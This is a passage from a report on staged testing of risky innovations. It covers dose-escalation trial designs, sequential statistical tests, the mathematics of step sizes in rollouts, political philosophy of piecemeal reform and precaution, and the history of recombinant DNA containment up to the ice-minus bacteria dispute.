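The true risks may follow none of the patterns that the investigators considered. *Continual reassessment method* argues that the model only has to be roughly right near the target dose, and its simulations supported this. Wheeler, Mander and colleagues later reported, in *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method*, that the method finds the right dose more accurately than the 3+3 rule and treats more patients at or near it. Jaki and colleagues cite figures of 55% of patients at the best dose with Bayesian designs of this kind, compared with 35% with 3+3. Most of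 this evidence comes from simulated trials, though, which leave out problems such as late data and disagreements about whether a reaction counts.

The ethical argument for the method also depends on who is in the trial. Healthy volunteers gain nothing from a higher dose, so there is no reason to raise it quickly towards a level that harms one person in four.

Doctors were slow to adopt the method. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) found that about 74% of dose-escalation trials published from 2020 to 2022 still used the 3+3 rule. Many practitioners regard the newer designs as a black box, and some hospitals have no statistician available to refit the model after each group. A compromise called BOIN (Bayesian optimal interval) does the calculations in advance, so doctors only have to look up the number of reactions in a table. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology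 Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* (Riviere, Andrillon and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of company trial plans from 2021 to 2024 in which 40% used 3+3 and 32% used BOIN. The two surveys covered different kinds of trial, so the fall from 74% to 40% probably exaggerates the change.

Both designs look for the highest tolerable dose, which may not be the best dose. Many newer cancer drugs block a specific molecule, and once it is blocked, a larger dose may add side effects without adding benefit. In 2021 the FDA began Project Optimus, which encourages companies to compare two or more doses early, preferably in a randomised trial, and to count milder and later side effects too.

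### Deciding while the results come in

Dose escalation is one case of the general problem of when to stop collecting evidence and decide. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a theory of this problem for the US government during the Second World War. His report was restricted until 1945, when a journal published it as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. His plainer account from the same year, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, describes a rule for adding cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. The investigator decides beforehand how much risk of each wrong choice is acceptable.

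Suppose testers are willing to release an agent that harms 1% of people but want to reject one that harms 10%, and will accept a 5% chance of each mistake. After each person, they divide the probability of the results so far if the agent is the dangerous one by their probability if it is the acceptable one. This ratio starts at 1. Each person harmed multiplies it by 10, because harm is ten times as likely with the dangerous agent. Each person unharmed multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. The testers reject the agent if the ratio reaches 19 and accept it if the ratio falls to 1/19. The threshold of 19 is the chance of correctly rejecting a dangerous agent (0.95) divided by the chance of wrongly rejecting an acceptable one (0.05).

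Under this rule, 31 unharmed people in a row are enough to accept the agent. With one injury, acceptance takes 56 unharmed people. Two injuries among the first 19 people are enough to reject it. The test needs about 40 people on average if the true risk is 1% and about 24 if it is 10%, whereas a fixed-size trial with the same error limits needs 61. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error risks needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two possibilities is true.

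The saving is largest when the agent is dangerous, which is when it matters most. But the method works best if each result arrives before the next person is exposed, and most trials recruit people faster than results come in. In trials comparing two treatments, interim results are also usually withheld from the doctors running the trial, and a separate committee reviews them every few months. In the 1970s statisticians adapted Wald's idea to a small number of these reviews, a method called group sequential testing.

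Each time a committee checks the results, it has another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and the committee will declare a difference whenever it sees one so large that chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. If it checks only once, at the end, it will wrongly declare a difference 5% of the time. If it checks five times at equal intervals, the figure rises to about 14%. It would be 23% if each check used entirely new data, but each one includes the results from earlier checks. A committee that kept checking forever would eventually declare a difference between two identical treatments.

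The remedy is to set a stricter limit at each look so that the total comes back to 5%. Stuart Pocock's 1977 version uses the same limit every time, about 1.6% for five looks. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 version is extremely strict at first and relaxes to about 4% at the last look. It suits trials whose early results are few and unstable, because only an overwhelming difference can end them early.

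Stricter limits also make a committee slower to react to a real difference. That delay is usually acceptable when the committee is judging whether a treatment works, because a false claim of benefit can mislead doctors for years. When it is judging whether the agent is hurting people, a false alarm may lead only to a pause and an investigation, so testers can reasonably use a looser limit for harm than for benefit. The European Medicines Agency's rule for healthy volunteers, which stops dosing after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused, does not adjust for repeated looks at the data.

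### How fast to expand

Once an agent has passed its first stage, the testers have to choose how much larger to make the next one. For an example calculated for this report, suppose the agent harms 1% of people and the testers plan stages of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people. They complete each stage and go on only if they have seen no harm.

| Stage | Chance that the stage takes place | People harmed if it does | Contribution to the average |
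|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 33% | 10 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 0.001 |

On average, the agent harms about 4 people in staged testing, compared with 111 if the testers exposed all 11,110 people at once. Most of the harm comes from the third stage, because one time in three the first 110 people are all unharmed and the testers go on to expose a thousand more.

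If the risk is ten times smaller, at 0.1%, the same stages still harm about 4 people on average, while exposing everyone at once harms 11. A rarer harm takes more people to discover but injures a smaller share of them, so the two effects almost cancel.

The general formula depends only on the step ratio, r. A stage of m people follows earlier stages totaling roughly m/(r − 1) people. When r is 10, for example, a stage of 1,000 people follows 110, which is close to 1,000/9. The expected number of injuries among those earlier people is x = pm/(r − 1). The stage goes ahead only if none of them were injured, which has a probability of about e^(−x). If it goes ahead, it harms pm people on average, which equals (r − 1)x. Each stage therefore contributes (r − 1) × x × e^(−x) to the total.

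From one stage to the next x grows r times, so the values of x are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, at a distance of ln r. Adding up x × e^(−x) at evenly spaced points gives approximately the area under its curve divided by the spacing. On a logarithmic scale that area is the integral of e^(−x) from zero to infinity, which is exactly 1. The average number of people harmed is therefore about

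(r − 1) / ln r

The formula includes neither the risk nor the final population, but it assumes that the first stage is small enough that it will probably harm nobody, and that the full population is large enough for the harm to appear eventually. For a step ratio of 10, the formula gives 3.9, close to the 4.3 in the example. The exact number rises and falls by about a tenth, depending on where the risk falls between the stages, and for much larger step ratios it can differ from the formula by more than half.

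Smaller steps harm fewer people but take longer. These are the figures for growing from a group of 10 to a group of 10 million:

| Step ratio | People harmed before the testers stop (average) | Increases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 20 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 13 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 6 |
| 100 | 21 | 3 |

Reducing the step ratio from 100 to 10 spares about 17 people from harm and adds three stages. Reducing it from 10 to 2 spares two or three more people and adds another fourteen stages. If each stage takes a month, the second reduction is worth making only for a very serious harm, or for an agent that nobody is in a hurry to use. Salk's last increase, from Pittsburgh to the national trial, was nearly sixtyfold. A series of steps that size would harm about 14 people on average.

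The formula, like the earlier example with groups of ten and thirty, assumes that injuries are independent and that testers recognise them before the next stage begins. If testers recognise only one injury in ten, they stop ten times later and the average rises tenfold, from 3.9 to 39 at a step ratio of 10. If they recognise every injury, but one stage too late, the average is multiplied by the step ratio, which also gives 39 at a ratio of 10 but only 2.9 at a ratio of 2. Small steps therefore help much more when the harm is slow to appear. The formula does not apply to a self-spreading hazard, which also harms people who were never in any stage.

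### What waiting is worth

The step ratio table lists injuries and months separately, and a tester has to weigh one against the other. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed how to do this for decisions that cannot be reversed. They studied the development of natural areas. A government can preserve a valley now and dam it later, but it cannot restore the valley after flooding it. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, preserving it for now has an additional value, because the government can use what it learns only if the valley is still there. Economists call this *option value*, and it exists even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk.

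Suppose a new product brings a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 400 if it is harmful, and the chance that it is harmful is 0.2. The expected value of releasing it immediately is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0, the same as abandoning it.

Now suppose the company can run a pilot first. The delay reduces the benefit by 5, and if the product is harmful, the pilot detects this nine times in ten. Leaving aside any harm during the pilot, the value becomes 0.8 × 95 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 400 = 76 − 8 = 68. All of the 68 comes from the company's freedom to cancel the release after a bad result, since the pilot does not make the product any safer. If the company had already decided to release whatever happened, the pilot would have negative value, because it would delay the benefit without changing the decision.

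In this example, the pilot avoids an average loss of 0.2 × 0.9 × 400 = 72 and loses an average of 0.8 × 5 = 4 through delay, so it is clearly worthwhile. It would still be worthwhile if the delay used up nearly 90 of the benefit instead of 5. If one safe product in ten failed the pilot by mistake, the pilot's net value would still be about 60.

Delay loses more than it saves when harm is unlikely or easy to undo. With the other figures unchanged, the pilot is worth running only if the chance of harm is above about 1.4%. At 1%, immediate release is worth 95, compared with just under 94 with the pilot. Or suppose the chance of harm is still 0.2, but the company can withdraw the product quickly enough to limit the loss from a harmful release to 20 instead of 400. Immediate release is then worth 76, slightly more than the 75.6 with the pilot. Arrow, Fisher and Henry emphasised that waiting has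 option value because a mistake would be permanent, or at least expensive to correct.

As in the argument over the drug lag, a delay often harms different people from the ones it protects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for people who monitor drug safety, warns that demanding too much data can reduce the total health benefit of new drugs.

The chance of harm is usually the most doubtful number in such a calculation. Using a pessimistic figure for it, such as the upper limit from the rule of three, can make a decision less safe. Winkler and colleagues illustrate this with a case from Smith's own family. His newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. By the rule of three, the test might give a false alarm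 in up to 3 of every 13,000 healthy babies, and with that figure the chance that she was ill was 1.8%. With their best estimate of the false alarm rate, one in 14,000, it was 5.3%. The cautious assumption about the test therefore made the danger to the child look about three times smaller. In the same way, a company that overstates the chance of harm will wait too long to expand, which is not safe if people need the product.

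The company can also use this calculation to decide when to stop testing. After the first pilot in the example, a second one of the same kind would catch nine in ten of the harmful products that the first had missed. That would avoid another 7.2 of loss at a further cost of 4, raising the value from 68 to about 71. A third would avoid only 0.7 for the same cost. Two pilots are therefore best, provided that the second has a fresh chance of finding the harm. If the first pilot missed it because the injury takes five years to appear, a second pilot of the same length will miss it too.

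## Trial and error as a rule for society, 1945–2016

From the 1940s onwards, several philosophers and political scientists argued that governments should handle decisions with unpredictable results much as a careful doctor handles a new drug, by making a limited change, looking for mistakes and correcting them before going further. A company can work out what waiting is worth if it can estimate its product's revenue and risk of harm. A government that wants to reorganise health insurance or build a network of nuclear power stations can seldom make such estimates, because the outcome depends on how millions of people respond.

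### Popper and the single institution

Karl Popper, an Austrian philosopher of science who had moved to New Zealand, made this case in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Much of the wording comes from a lecture he wrote in 1940, which the blogger leontrolski reprints in *Karl Popper on rewrites* (2022). Popper attacked what he called Utopian engineering, in which a government draws up a blueprint of the ideal society and rebuilds everything to match. He preferred "piecemeal" engineering, in which the government picks an urgent evil, such as sickness or unemployment, and changes one institution to reduce it.

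Popper's main reason was that nobody has enough experience of rebuilding a whole society to predict the results. If a government changes everything at once and life gets worse, it cannot tell which change was to blame. If it changes only the health insurance system, it can usually trace the fault and repair the damage. Econlib's *fine tuning policy* quotes Popper's description of a reformer who goes step by step, "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved".

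Popper acknowledged that engineers can plan entire factories from blueprints, but argued that they can do so only because earlier engineers made most of the possible mistakes on models and older factories.

Popper also thought that a Utopian government would stop hearing about its errors. Rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for years, so the planners have to ignore most complaints, including those that would have shown the plan was failing. Alexander (2024) gives Soviet examples in *We can work it out*. Planners measured success by the amount of raw material used, and in 1957 Nikita Khrushchev complained that sofas were getting bigger and chandeliers were so heavy that they might pull out of the ceiling. If the plan called for 1,000 coffins in a district and only 800 people died, the funeral directors still had to make all 1,000. Alexander points out that Popper had shown only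 that nobody yet knew how to plan a whole society, not that nobody could learn. The Soviet record supports Popper's conclusion better than his own argument does.

### Lindblom and the next small step

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that most officials already worked by small steps and should stop apologising for it. In *The Science of 'Muddling Through'*, Lindblom (1959) imagines an administrator who has to deal with inflation. An administrator following the textbook method would rank every value that matters to society, list every possible policy (including the abolition of all prices and markets), predict the results of each and choose the best. No one has the time or knowledge to do this. A real administrator aims at something simple, such as keeping prices level, and compares a few familiar policies, using the record of similar small steps to help predict what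 each would do. He expects only partial success and knows he will have to decide again soon.

In a passage that Acquisition Talk quotes in *DoD should control R&D programs incrementally, not through lifecycle controls predicted up-front* (2020), Lindblom argues that proceeding step by step protects the administrator from serious lasting mistakes. He has learned from earlier steps what further steps of the same kind are likely to do. Each new step also tests his last prediction, and he can often correct an error before it grows.

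Lindblom and Popper mostly had in mind small changes to rules that apply to everybody. If a government raises income tax by one percentage point, every taxpayer pays the increase at once. Staged testing limits the number of people exposed, but the change itself can be drastic. Between 1968 and 1982, American researchers paid a guaranteed income to several thousand families in the Income Maintenance Experiments. Van de Poel notes that they ran these as randomised trials as far as possible. A guaranteed income would have been a radical policy for the United States, but the experiments exposed very few Americans to it.

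A small change for everyone is easier to undo and understand, but reformers can learn from it only about policies close to the present one. They can learn about a very different policy by trying it on a few people, provided that those few respond as the whole country would.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British writer David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his summary: while a technology is young enough to control, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it, and by the time they know, control has become "costly and slow". For example, a city council in 1905 could easily have restricted cars, but it had little reason to, since nobody had seen a motorway or a car-dependent suburb. By 1965 the harm was plain,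 but half the city lived too far from work to manage without a car.

Collingridge responded to the dilemma mainly by trying to keep decisions correctable, so that a society could still fix mistakes it discovered late. He advised governments to keep several technologies available, prefer options with low fixed costs, and choose systems in which people would notice mistakes quickly and could fix them at little expense. Most later writers have instead tried to escape the dilemma by predicting effects earlier.

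Suppose an electricity company expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new capacity, though demand may turn out to be half that. One large power station costs 1,000 million, and the company must commit to it now. Ten small ones cost 120 million each, and the company can stop building when it has enough. All ten would cost 1,200 million, a fifth more than the large station, but if demand is low, the company builds only five and spends 600 million. The small stations are cheaper on average if the chance of low demand is more than one in three.

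Collingridge listed four warning signs of an inflexible technology: a long construction time, large units, heavy investment and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. He concluded that societies should avoid decisions they cannot take in increments. Taken literally, that rule would exclude railway tunnels, which are useless until they are complete, so it is better used as a reason to be suspicious of such decisions than as a ban on them.

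Staged testing eases the dilemma by supplying some of the missing knowledge while the technology is still in limited enough use to withdraw. But a trial of fifty cars in 1905 would have revealed accidents and noise, and nothing about car-dependent suburbs.

### Wildavsky against "trial without error"

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had just published an article claiming that a society which refuses all risks runs the greatest risk of all. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to a science magazine, he said he still believed this. He thought that critics of technology wanted to replace trial and error with a rule of no trials without a guarantee against error, and he said the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

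The first models of anything are unreliable, and people make later ones safer by using the early ones and fixing what goes wrong. Fewer trials therefore leave more errors uncorrected. Proving that no harm will occur is also extremely expensive, because people can imagine endlessly more harms than have happened. Only large organisations can pay for the proof, so smaller competitors disappear and everyone comes to depend on a few big systems. An unforeseen failure in one of those systems then does more damage.

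Wildavsky accepted some precautions. He wanted a balance between anticipation, which means preventing harm in advance, and resilience, the ability to cope with harm after it appears. He would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy industry. As Short (1990) explains in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that anticipation is the better strategy only when people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it. Otherwise society should rely mainly on resilience and sample the unknown "in small doses".

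Wildavsky also pointed out that society keeps getting safer although new hazards keep appearing, and inferred that new things must prevent more harm than they cause. Short objects that many of these "new" hazards already existed, and that scientists discovered them by monitoring public health more closely, often with government support. That monitoring is part of the reason people live longer, so the safety record supports anticipation as well as resilience.

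The history of drugs also shows that trial and error can do needless harm. Starting with small doses, as Wildavsky advised, would have prevented most of the deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide, but only if someone had made the company do it.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental lawyers and campaigners developed the opposite approach, the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. The best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They are not supposed to wait for proof of harm, but the rule does not require them to forbid anything.

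The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 is much stronger. For activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature, it states that "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in Wisconsin in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

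| Approach | May a small trial begin? | What allows wider use? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak precaution | Usually, with cost-effective protection | A judgement that weighs uncertain but serious harm |
| Strong precaution | Only after the possible harms are understood | Proof of safety by the developer |
| Wildavsky's trial and error | Yes, without central approval in most cases | More benefit than harm in use |
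| Staged testing | Yes, if the testers can limit the harm | A review of the results so far |

Staged testing is compatible with weak precaution and often a way to carry it out. The European directive on genetically modified organisms, for example, cites the precautionary principle and requires developers to go step by step.

Read strictly, the strong form rules out even the first stage of testing. By the rule of three, about three million people must be exposed without harm to show that a risk is below one in a million. A developer who is forbidden to expose anyone until the risk is known can never collect that evidence. Doing without a new product can also be harmful, as it was for the children who caught polio while waiting for Salk's vaccine.

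The strong form of the precautionary principle is easier to defend when one mistake could do enormous and permanent harm. Wildavsky's argument depends on people surviving their errors and using what they learn. If a single release destroyed a species, improving the product afterward would not undo the loss. Supporters of precaution can therefore accept staged tests of a new drug but reject even a small release of something that spreads by itself.

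They also have reason to fear that developers will treat a clean result from a small trial as proof of safety. Someone who agrees with Wildavsky would worry instead that regulators will demand a perfect result at each gate, which would again require trial without error. Writing the stopping rule in advance partly addresses both worries, since it commits the developer to stopping at a given level of harm and the regulator to tolerating anything less.

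Van de Poel objects instead that both precaution and conventional risk assessment rely too much on imagining effects beforehand, which leaves people unprepared for surprises. This focus on prediction can also draw attention to thrilling but unlikely disasters. His example is "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny robots copy themselves until they have consumed everything on the planet. Eric Drexler, the engineer who invented the scenario, later said that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention.

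### Society as a laboratory

In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983), the philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger argued that introducing a technology is a kind of experiment on people when nobody can know its effects until they use it. They concluded that engineers owe the public something like the informed consent that doctors owe their patients. In *Society as a Laboratory* (1994), the German sociologists Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer wrote of "real-world experiments" and focused on how unpredictable the risks are. A European Union expert group warned in 2007 that companies and governments raise serious ethical questions if they routinely enrol citizens in experiments without calling them experiments.

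The word "experiment" also implies duties beyond consent. Kroes explains in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* that people run experiments to learn, so somebody has to monitor the effects, and that they usually run them under conditions that let them stop. Most product launches have neither the monitoring nor a way to stop. According to *Editors' Overview*, an introduction to a collection on the subject, Kroes doubts that control can mean the same thing outside the laboratory. Nobody can hold the rest of a society constant while it takes up the smartphone, the way a chemist holds the temperature constant while changing the pressure.

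The idea would also be meaningless if it covered every new object. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental only if people have little experience of using it. By this test, Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental, while a bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be only partly experimental. After more than fifty years of nuclear power, operators know a good deal about running reactors but very little about storing waste for 10,000 years.

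### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

To decide when such experiments are acceptable, van de Poel started from three sets of rules for research on people: the Nuremberg Code, the World Medical Association's Helsinki Declaration and the American federal regulations. He sorted their articles under four principles of medical ethics, then adapted them to technology. The Nuremberg Code turned out to contain nothing about justice, such as a fair choice of subjects. His sixteen conditions fall into four groups:

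| Principle | Conditions, in brief |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Use other ways of learning first; monitor; be able to change or stop; contain the risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible; keep society able to cope with surprises |
| Do good | Have reason to expect a social benefit; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respect people's choices | Inform them; get democratic approval; give them influence; let them withdraw |
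| Be fair | Protect vulnerable people; share hazards and benefits fairly; reverse any harm or compensate for it |

He took the condition on gradual scaling from Popper, the one on flexibility from Collingridge, and the one on coping with surprises from Wildavsky. He does not say how fast to scale up. The calculations with step ratios give a rough answer for harms to individuals, but none for harms to a whole community.

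Experimenters have to contain harm only "as far as reasonably possible". This is looser than the Nuremberg Code, which forbids most experiments that are likely to kill or disable, but nobody can promise to prevent a harm that nobody has yet thought of. The condition on reversibility has a similar gap. Experimenters must compensate for harm they cannot undo, but they can do so only if someone traces it to them, and a company may have closed by the time a slow harm appears.

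Consent was the hardest to adapt. Martin and Schinzinger had suggested that when engineers cannot ask everyone, a group representing people with similar interests and risks could consent for them. Van de Poel points out that if the group must be unanimous, a single member can block the project, and if a majority is enough, the outvoted members have not consented. He therefore uses the four conditions in the third row of the table, which together serve the purpose of consent.

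He leaves out the common requirement that the benefits outweigh the risks, because experimenters often know too little about either to compare them. He requires only that they can reasonably expect some benefit. He offers the conditions as a framework for argument, warns against using them as a checklist, and says that stronger moral reasons can override them. This is sensible for such a varied subject, but it means two honest regulators could apply all sixteen conditions to the same project and disagree.

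### Effects that appear only at full scale

Popper imagined opponents of piecemeal reform objecting that an experiment with socialism in one village proves nothing, because the village still buys and sells in a capitalist country. He agreed about the village, and argued that reformers should instead change one institution under normal conditions, as when a government introduces a new tax. But a national tax is a realistic test only because everyone pays it, so this approach loses the protection of trying a change on a small group first.

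From 1985 to 1989, Tennessee randomly assigned about 11,600 young children in 79 schools to classes of different sizes. Children in classes of 13 to 17 did clearly better in reading and mathematics than those in classes of 22 to 25. In 1996, California began cutting class sizes for the same ages from about 30 to 20 statewide, at a cost of more than a billion dollars a year.

Tennessee had needed few extra teachers for its trial. California needed thousands at once, and within about two years the share of teachers in those grades who were not fully qualified rose from about 2% to more than 12%. The economists Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin found in 2009 that smaller classes did raise scores in California, but that the inexperienced and uncertified teachers cancelled part of the gain, especially in schools with many poor or minority children. Tennessee's trial could not have shown this,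 however well its researchers had run it, because a shortage of teachers appears only when every school is hiring. (California's classes were also larger than Tennessee's small ones, so scale may not explain all of the difference.)

Competition can make the results of a small trial even more misleading. Suppose a town has 100 jobs and 200 people looking for work, and coaches 20 of them in writing applications. Fourteen of those 20 find jobs, or 70%. The other 180 people get the remaining 86 jobs, or 48%. The coaching appears to raise a person's chances by 22 percentage points. But coaching everyone would not increase the number of people who find work, because there would still be only 100 jobs.

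Testers can look for this effect by varying how many people they treat in each place. In a French experiment published in 2013, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues offered job coaching to none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the eligible young jobseekers in each of 235 areas. Those with coaching did better at first, but partly at the expense of those without it, and the programme had very little net benefit. This design shows what happens when a whole town takes part, but not when a whole country does, so it cannot reveal large-scale effects like California's shortage.

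A state can still expand in stages. If California had started with a fifth of its schools, it would probably have seen the shortage developing, and it would have had large classes left for comparison.

Alexander raises the related objection that some problems have to be solved together. A city that removes parking spaces may lose shoppers, and a city that adds buses while parking is still easy may run them half empty, yet doing both could improve the centre. A reformer who tested one change at a time would reject both. Alexander cites Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the British reforms after 1945 as successful packages that stopped well short of rebuilding society.

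This is a strong objection to Popper's advice to change one institution at a time, but a weaker one to staged testing, because a city can try the whole package in one district. Alexander adds that conditions may get worse before they improve. The testers would then have to observe for long enough to see the improvement, and accept more harm if it never comes.

### Steps that are hard to take back

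Many small steps can add up to a commitment that nobody chose. Collingridge called one way this happens the hedging circle. Planners expect demand for electricity to grow, and they build extra capacity because they fear shortages more than a surplus. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more power. The growth seems to confirm the forecast, so the planners build again. Each decision looks reasonable, but the country gradually loses the chance to rely on smaller plants or on saving energy.

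Suppose a city moves its households to a new heating system in stages, and the system turns out to do £300 of harm to each household. Switching a household back costs £100 while the supplier of the old fuel is in business, and £500 after it has closed. If a review found the harm before the supplier closed, the city would switch everyone back. A later review could still find the harm, but the city would keep a system it should never have adopted, because switching back would cost more than the harm.

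The city can meet this objection by paying the old supplier to stay open until the last gate, or by requiring the new company to set money aside for removal. Both cost money, and Collingridge accepted that flexible systems often give up economies of scale. Popper had warned that powerful interests attach themselves to a Utopian plan and defend it against the evidence. This happens with gradual programmes too, so a reviewer with no stake in the programme matters more at the later gates than at the first.

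### People exposed without being asked

Some group has to be exposed first, and when a technology affects a whole neighbourhood, that group may never have agreed to it. In the example at the start of the report, where an agent harms one person in ten, each member of the first group of ten faces a 10% risk. People outside the two test groups face an average risk of about one in 700, because the agent will probably fail the test before it reaches them.

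If the alternative is to release the product to everyone at once, staging leaves the first group no worse off, since they would have faced the same 10% risk anyway. If the alternative is not to release it at all, the first group takes a risk for other people's benefit. Wildavsky accepted this as necessary for progress. Under his "rule of sacrifice", a system stays safe as a whole because some of its parts take risks, and he complained that everyone now answers "Not me". Short argues that this view ignores fairness, and that vague future benefits will not reassure people who may suffer from other people's errors.

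Lindblom thought the political system would protect such people because every important interest has a watchdog, as *Assessing incrementalism* summarises his view. This is true of doctors and car makers, but much less so of tenants on short leases or people not yet born. Collingridge went further and wanted each interest group to have a veto. This is more workable than giving every individual a veto, but Genus and Stirling note that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected.

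Van de Poel's conditions on influence, withdrawal and fair shares are meant to fill this gap, though people who live near a test site cannot easily withdraw. Developers can more easily choose the first site fairly, by drawing lots among suitable towns or by starting where people expect to gain most from the technology. But they have a reason to start where they expect the least resistance, as drug companies once did in prisons, so the body that approves the experiment should also approve the first site.

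## Genetically modified organisms: from laboratory to field, 1974–2026

Biologists who began altering DNA in the 1970s limited exposure mainly through containment, either by preventing an organism's escape or by making sure that it would die if it got out. Giving a new pill to fifty people limits exposure to those fifty, but releasing fifty modified bacteria into a stream sets no such limit, because bacteria multiply. If they double every hour, there are more than 50 million after 20 hours, and starting with five delays this by only a little over three hours. Later stages of testing came to involve weaker barriers as well as larger numbers.

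Suppose each organism leaves m surviving offspring on average. If m is below 1, the population dies out, and N escaped organisms lead to a total of about N/(1 − m) organisms, including the original N. A thousand escaped organisms lead to 2,000 in all if m is 0.5, and 100,000 if m is 0.99. If m is above 1, the population can grow until it runs out of food or space, and the number that escaped hardly matters.

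### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and have bacteria copy the result, known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might carry tumour genes from person to person, and he postponed the experiment.

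Researchers at a 1973 conference wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences, which set up a committee on the safety of recombinant DNA work. According to National Academies Press' *Historical Overview of Nucleic Acid Biotechnology*, the committee published a letter in two leading journals in 1974 calling for a voluntary pause while scientists evaluated the risks. The letter was chiefly concerned with experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, the ability to make toxins, or DNA from animal viruses. Recombinant DNA had not yet harmed anyone, whereas the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 had both followed disasters.

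In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Some wanted research to go ahead without special rules, and others thought the dangers called for restrictions, even if self-imposed. They agreed on a statement of principles that containment should match the estimated risk of each experiment. It should be strictest at the beginning, when people knew least, and change as they learned more.

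### The NIH guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines graded physical containment from P1, an ordinary laboratory with careful habits, to P4, with airlocks, sealed cabinets and showers. They also graded biological containment from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant using K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown for decades. An EK2 strain was weakened further, so that no more than about one cell in 100 million could survive or pass on its new DNA outside the laboratory. EK3 required tests in animals or people to confirm those weaknesses.

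A researcher could make up for weaker physical containment (P) with stronger biological containment (EK), or the reverse. Random pieces of DNA from monkeys and other primates might contain viruses able to infect people, so experiments with them required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. Experiments with DNA from bacteria that already exchanged genes with *E. coli* required only the lowest levels, P1 and EK1.

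Even with EK2 bacteria, a larger culture would leave more survivors after a spill. A dense culture holds about a billion bacteria per millilitre, so ten litres hold about 10 trillion. If one EK2 cell in 100 million survives, a spill of ten litres leaves 100,000 survivors, compared with 100 from a ten-millilitre tube. The 1976 guidelines restricted cultures of more than ten litres if the bacteria made something harmful, and prohibited deliberate release outdoors.

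In 1978 the NIH relaxed the containment rules for many laboratory experiments. According to National Academies Press, experience had shown that many of the risks had been greatly overestimated or did not exist. The most useful evidence came from people who had looked for harm. When volunteers swallowed K-12, a laboratory strain of E. coli, it disappeared from their guts within days. Infectious disease specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that K-12 lacked too many of the traits of a successful pathogen for added DNA to make it cause epidemics. NIH scientists also put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into K-12, fed the live bacteria to mice, and reported in 1979 that the mice had not become infected.

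The uneventful years in other laboratories were weaker evidence, since a worker who carried modified bacteria without symptoms would probably never have known it. Nearly all of the evidence concerned a feeble laboratory strain, so biologists could learn little from it about bacteria meant to live outdoors.

### Ice-minus bacteria

The 1978 guidelines kept the general ban on outdoor release but let the NIH director grant exceptions. In 1980, researchers at Stanford asked to plant modified maize, and Cornell University later asked to plant modified tomatoes and tobacco. The NIH approved both tests, but neither took place.

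The third request came from the University of California at Berkeley in 1982. *Pseudomonas syringae*, a bacterium that lives on leaves, makes a protein on which ice crystals form at a few degrees below freezing. Without these bacteria, water on a leaf can stay liquid at about −5 °C, and the plant may escape frost damage. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos deleted the gene for the protein and wanted to spray the "ice-minus" bacteria on crops so that they would occupy the leaves before the natural bacteria arrived.

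The NIH's advisory committee asked for a revised plan and then approved it. A campaign group, the Foundation on Economic Trends, sued, and in 1984 a federal judge blocked the test because the committee had not adequately considered the environmental effects. An appeals court upheld that part of the ruling in 1985, and neither court had to decide whether the bacteria were dangerous.

Meanwhile, the company Advanced Genetic Sciences had applied to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to run its own test. The EPA approved it in November 1985, then suspended the permit and fined the company after learning that its staff had already injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of its Oakland headquarters. The company argued that bacteria under the bark were still contained. The dispute shows that when barriers define the stages of testing, much can depend on what counts as inside the laboratory.

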